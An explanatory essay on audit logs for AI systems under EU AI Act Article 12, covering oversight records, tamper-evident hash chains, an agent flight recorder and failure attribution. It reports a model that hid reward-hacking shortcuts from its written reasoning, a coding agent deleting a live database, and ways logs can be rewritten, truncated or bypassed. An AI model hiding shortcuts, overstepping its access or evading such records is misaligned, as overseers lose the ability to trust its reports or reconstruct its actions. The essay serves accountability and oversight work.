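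A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so one lawful sale before that date also exempts later copies of the same design. A company that sells its first copy of a screening tool in November 2027 could keep selling that design for years without adding logging. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes. The regulation does not specify whether replacing a tool's underlying language model counts as a significant change, so it is unclear whether the tool would remain exempt.

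### Did a person make the decision?

Even if the employer in the example had kept every log, the applicant might not learn whether a person had considered her application. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that this weakness is common. Current logs typically record inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, but according to the paper, many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that never took place. It calls the missing information the "interaction-trace gap" and concludes that ordinary logs don't meet Article 12 where people and high-risk systems work together.

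The paper proposes a minimum set of additional entries. In the hiring example they might record:

- transfers of authority, such as the recruiter leaving the first selection to the tool;
- the tool's declared and actual role, for instance if the employer calls it advisory but recruiters never open a CV with a low score;
- oversight checkpoints, where a recruiter reviews a result or skips the review;
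- repairs, such as a recruiter correcting a misread CV;
- "grounding" signals, which might show whether the recruiter and the tool were working from the same facts;
- the person who owned the final decision.

The paper's evidence is thin. It applies the schema to a synthetic hiring workflow, which can show what the extra entries would look like but not how often real logs lack them or whether they would change the outcome of an investigation. Its real case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. A chatbot on the airline's website had told Jake Moffatt that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada refused his claim and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer, but the tribunal disagreed and awarded damages. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, so the tribunal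 could decide who was responsible without an interaction log. The case shows that companies do dispute responsibility for what their AI systems produce. But a customer-service chatbot like this is not on the Act's high-risk list, so Article 12 would not have covered it.

The wording of Article 12 supports part of the argument, because one purpose of the logs is to help deployers monitor the system, and an employer would find that hard without knowing how often recruiters overrule the tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly treats the ability to reconstruct who authorised an action as a legal obligation for high-risk systems. It adds that the Act prescribes outcomes and leaves the design to the provider, which makes it difficult to argue that the law requires a particular schema.

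However, Article 12 requires only remote biometric identification systems to log who checked a result. This requirement would be unnecessary if it already applied to every high-risk system. The Act covers human oversight in Article 14, which requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, and in Article 26, which requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee them. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) treats logging and oversight as separate duties. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) also treats Article 14 as the stronger basis for demanding evidence of oversight, and accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty. The paper on the interaction-trace gap is therefore persuasive about what investigators need but overstates what Article 12 requires. An employer could have compliant logs and still be unable to prove that anyone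 supervised the tool. IAPP, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, recommends that deployers document the named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, what should trigger an intervention and whom to alert.

The draft standard ISO/IEC 24970 lists human oversight among the triggers for logging. Another draft, prEN 18229-1, counts the absence of an expected change as an event, which could cover a recruiter skipping a review. A log may show that a recruiter clicked "confirm" four seconds after opening a file, but it would still not show what the recruiter considered.

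*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed software to trace its calls to language models, partly to comply with Article 12. The logs identify the client organisation that used the system but not the person who checked the result. To record who that person was, the company would have to change how users log in and how the system stores its records, and naming reviewers could conflict with their privacy.

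## Proposals for recording how language models and agents are built and used

Researchers called for audit trails in AI before the EU drafted Article 12. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on the aircraft flight recorder, to record what a robot senses and the internal states behind its decisions. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and colleagues asked standards bodies to develop audit-trail requirements for safety-critical AI. Joshua Kroll argued in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) that investigators need to know how and why people built a system as well as how it worked.

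Kroll's point matters especially for language models, because several companies may shape a model before anyone uses it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single log that covers the whole process. Companies already hold many of the facts this log would need, but they are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The summaries that developers publish with a model describe it at one moment, and engineers' tools often don't record who approved a change.

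### What to record, from training data to incidents

The proposed log follows a model through five stages:

- **Pretraining.** The developer records the sources and licences of its data, how it filtered them, the training settings, and the decision to release the model.
- **Choosing a base model.** A company that builds on someone else's model records the exact version, any restrictions on its use, the intended purpose, and who is responsible for it.
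- **Adaptation and testing.** The company links each training run to a version of the dataset. If it only writes instructions for the model or connects it to tools, it records versions of those instead. It also records what it tested and who judged the system ready.
- **Deployment.** The log shows which version ran where, with which instructions, settings and safety filters, for which users, and who could change it or withdraw it.
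- **Operation.** The company records usage, routine checks, complaints and incidents, along with who handled each incident and what they decided.

The log records people's decisions alongside technical events, so that it shows who approved a step as well as what happened. An approval might authorise a dataset or a release. A waiver allows someone to depart from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a statement that someone vouches for, such as that the company has a licence for its data. Each entry names the person who decided and gives their reasons, the limits they set and the evidence they relied on.

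Ojewale and colleagues divide the software into three layers. In the capture layer, small programs attached to the company's existing tools send an event whenever a training run ends or a setting changes, and staff enter their decisions through a form. The store layer adds every event to one log, using common identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. The use layer lets an auditor filter the log by identifier and date, compare two versions, check for tampering and export the evidence. A regulator or industry could add its own rules, such as requiring an approval entry before any deployment entry.

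### The mortgage assistant

In one of the paper's two scenarios, a bank adapts a language model to answer customers' mortgage questions, while loan officers still make the lending decisions. Months after the launch, a customer follows the assistant's guidance and then learns from the underwriters that the recommended mortgage doesn't suit the customer's income and risk profile. The bank has to find out which version gave the advice, what instructions it had and who approved its release.

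Suppose the log records that on May 1 the risk committee approved version 7 for a pilot with 5% of customers. On May 8 the head of mortgages waived the affordability test, and on May 9 engineers released version 7 to everyone. An ordinary deployment log would contain only the release. With all three entries, investigators can see that the bank waived a relevant test the day before the release, and know whom to ask.

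Ojewale and colleagues accept that an audit trail establishes the order of events but does not explain what caused them. Anyone using the trail still has to work out why, for example, an assistant recommended a particular mortgage.

The proof of concept is an open-source library that records training runs, requests to a running model and human approvals. It shows that the parts can work together, but it was not tested in the field. The bank in the example is hypothetical, so nobody yet knows whether busy staff would record their waivers honestly, or whether auditors would find the log easier to use than the scattered files.

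### How a hash chain exposes an edit

After the complaint, the head of mortgages has a motive to change the log. The library guards against this with a hash chain. A hash function computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint, and changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint. The library's fingerprints have 64 characters, which the table shortens to three.

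| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Committee approves pilot | start | 4c1 |
| 2 | Affordability test waived | 4c1 | 9e7 |
| 3 | Version 7 released to all | 9e7 | b20 |

Suppose the head of mortgages changes "waived" to "passed" in entry 2. A checking program recomputes the fingerprint of entry 1 and gets 4c1, which matches the log. The edited text of entry 2 produces 5d3, but the log contains 9e7, so the check fails at entry 2. If the head of mortgages also replaces 9e7 with 5d3, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 still lists 9e7 as the previous fingerprint, so the check fails there.

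To get past the check, the head of mortgages also has to recompute entry 3. The whole file then passes because every fingerprint matches the altered record. A computer can redo thousands of entries a second, so the chain alone offers little protection against someone who controls the file and knows how it works.

The same chain cannot reveal that somebody has cut entries from the end. If the bank deletes entry 3, the first two still match, since neither depends on what came later. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the log, but this is not true of the last entries in a bare chain. The chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If engineers release version 8 by a route that bypasses the logging software, an auditor needs an independent source, such as the cloud provider's bills, to discover it.

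Digital signatures make a log harder to rewrite. If the risk committee signs its approvals with a secret key, the head of mortgages can't forge an approval without that key. But a bank that controls all the keys can rewrite the log and sign it again, and the signatures on the remaining entries don't show that the last entry is missing.

Sending fingerprints to an outside party gives stronger protection. If the bank sends its latest fingerprint, b20, to a timestamping service on the evening of May 9, a rewritten log would end in a different fingerprint, and a shortened one would no longer contain b20. The service never needs to see the entries. The bank could still rewrite anything it logged after the last fingerprint it sent, and the fingerprints would not reveal events that were never logged.

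### A flight recorder for agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these protections in a recorder for AI agents. In one example, a coding agent deletes a company's live database, and the company then needs to know what command ran, which safety rule checked it and whether a person approved it.

The recorder stores eight kinds of information about each action:

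- what the model proposed to do;
- which safety rules checked the proposal, and their verdicts;
- who approved it, if anyone;
- the command that actually ran;
- its effects;
- the documents and earlier results the agent had used;
- the versions of the software involved;
- which other agent, if any, had delegated the task.

Recording the model's proposed action separately from the command that was run helps to locate faults. If the model proposed deleting a test database but the command deleted the live one, the error arose in the software between them.

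The recorder chains the events, groups them into batches (of 100 in the main tests) and computes one fingerprint for each batch. It publishes that fingerprint on a blockchain, a public ledger with copies on many computers. The blockchain is meant for disputes between companies that have not agreed on a neutral party in advance. If they have, a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler.

To test the protections, the researchers tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The bare chain detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing the ones at the last entry. It detected no forks, in which an operator keeps two consistent histories and shows each to different people. The full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork.

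The full recorder took about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. For 100,000 events, the researchers projected a publishing cost of $2.30 on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Publishing in larger batches costs less but leaves more of the latest events unprotected. At one event a second, a batch of 100 leaves up to the last 100 seconds of events unprotected.

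The separate fields also made searching easier. In a simulated attack, searching the plain log for safety checks by keyword returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured log returned only the relevant one. However, the researchers wrote both the failures and the queries, and did not compare the recorder with a mature commercial tool. They used their only real agent data, 38 events from five coding tasks, to test speed and storage.

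The recorder cannot detect actions that bypass it, and nobody can trust new entries after an attacker takes over the machine. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, but have not built, a system that sends every action through hardware that can prove which software it is running. This would make bypassing the recorder harder.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Even a complete, unaltered log can leave the cause of a failure unclear. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find the cause by reading the log. The study collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together to answer questions. Three experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have led to success. This took them about 84 hours, and each was unsure of 15% to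 30% of the cases.

The main tests used GPT-4o, which read each log all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases. The best result for identifying the decisive step was 14.2%, barely above the 11.6% average for random guessing. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

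Later methods do much better on the same collection. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace how an error passes from one agent to another, then use a model to judge whether correcting a suspected step would have made the task succeed. They found the right step in 50.0% of failures from automatically assembled teams and 32.8% of failures from a human-designed team. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached 45.4% and 33.3% by training a program on a language model's internal signals. In November, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, reran ten earlier methods on this collection and another with much longer logs. Their own method beat the best of the ten by about two to three percentage points while processing at least 66% less text.

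The figures are much higher for errors that researchers planted. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step for 90.9% of planted errors but only 27.1% of natural ones. Jin and colleagues reached 91.4% on planted errors and between 27% and 36% on natural ones from two systems. Part of the gap arises because the logs with planted errors averaged six entries and the natural ones 27, so there were fewer wrong answers to choose from. Duan and colleagues also had 6,257 planted failures and only 218 natural ones. An investigator of a real accident should still expect results closer to the lower figures.

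More complete logs help investigators find the step where an AI system went wrong. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator logs that contained only what each agent had written, and it found the right step 17% of the time. Adding the information each agent had received and a description of the system raised this to 30%. Letting the investigator rerun the system from a suspected step raised it to 33%. A bank that uses an AI assistant would therefore do well to log the documents the assistant retrieves as well as the answers it gives.

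Researchers also disagree about what counts as the cause of a failure, even when they have the same log. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Zhang and colleagues' rule treats the invention as the decisive step, because it is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until then.

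Some failures have no single decisive step that anyone can verify. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that rerunning the task could verify such a step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In another collection, 81.1% of the logs contained more than one error.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that investigators cannot tell from a finished log whether an event caused a failure or merely happened alongside it. They want investigators to restore the agent to a saved point, change only the suspected cause and let the agent continue. To do this for the mortgage assistant, the bank would need a working copy of version 7, not just a log entry naming it.

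Even a saved copy may not behave as the original did. The two researchers saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random. Nine of the restored copies diverged from the original run when the failure rate was 5%, and 20 diverged when it was 20%, although each copy's fingerprint matched. The saved files omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Restoring that position made all 24 copies match the original run. The final scores never differed, so it is unclear how often such an omission would mislead an investigator.

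### Logs and a model's own account

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not accurately explain what they did. The model produces the reasoning itself, whereas separate software can record the command and its result, and the two accounts can differ.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

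Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their recorder. They note that it varies between models, may contain private information, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. But leaving it out loses useful leads, since the model in Google's run discussed some of its shortcuts in its reasoning. A company that keeps the reasoning should label it as the model's own account and check it against the recorded actions.

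### Who may read developers' records

Developers hold most of the records about how they trained and tested their models. In late 2026, two of them gave outside evaluators more access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

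OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The comparison with bank examiners is imperfect because the law gives examiners the right to see a bank's records, and the SEC the right to see a broker's, while the AI evaluators depend on terms agreed with the company they are examining. A bank whose assistant runs on the developer's model gets no access under these arrangements, and neither does the customer who received bad advice.

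Privacy is one objection to wider access. A mortgage assistant's logs contain details of customers' finances, and a record of every staff decision could be used to monitor workers. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging fingerprints and basic facts about each conversation, keeping the full text in a separate store under tighter control, and logging every inspection of the records. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys. But if a court orders the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, every event in it becomes readable.

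Permanent logs can conflict with a duty to delete personal data. If the logged text is encrypted, a company can destroy the keys, which makes the text unreadable but leaves the chain of log entries intact. Whether this satisfies the GDPR depends partly on what the remaining information reveals about a person.

Developers also object that their records contain trade secrets. Ojewale and colleagues reply that a developer can publish a signed reference to a record without revealing its contents. The reference might include the model's version, the record's fingerprint and a statement that the developer completed a specific safety test. If a court later orders the developer to produce the record, the fingerprint will show whether anyone has changed it. Until then, the bank has to trust the developer that the test was a good one.
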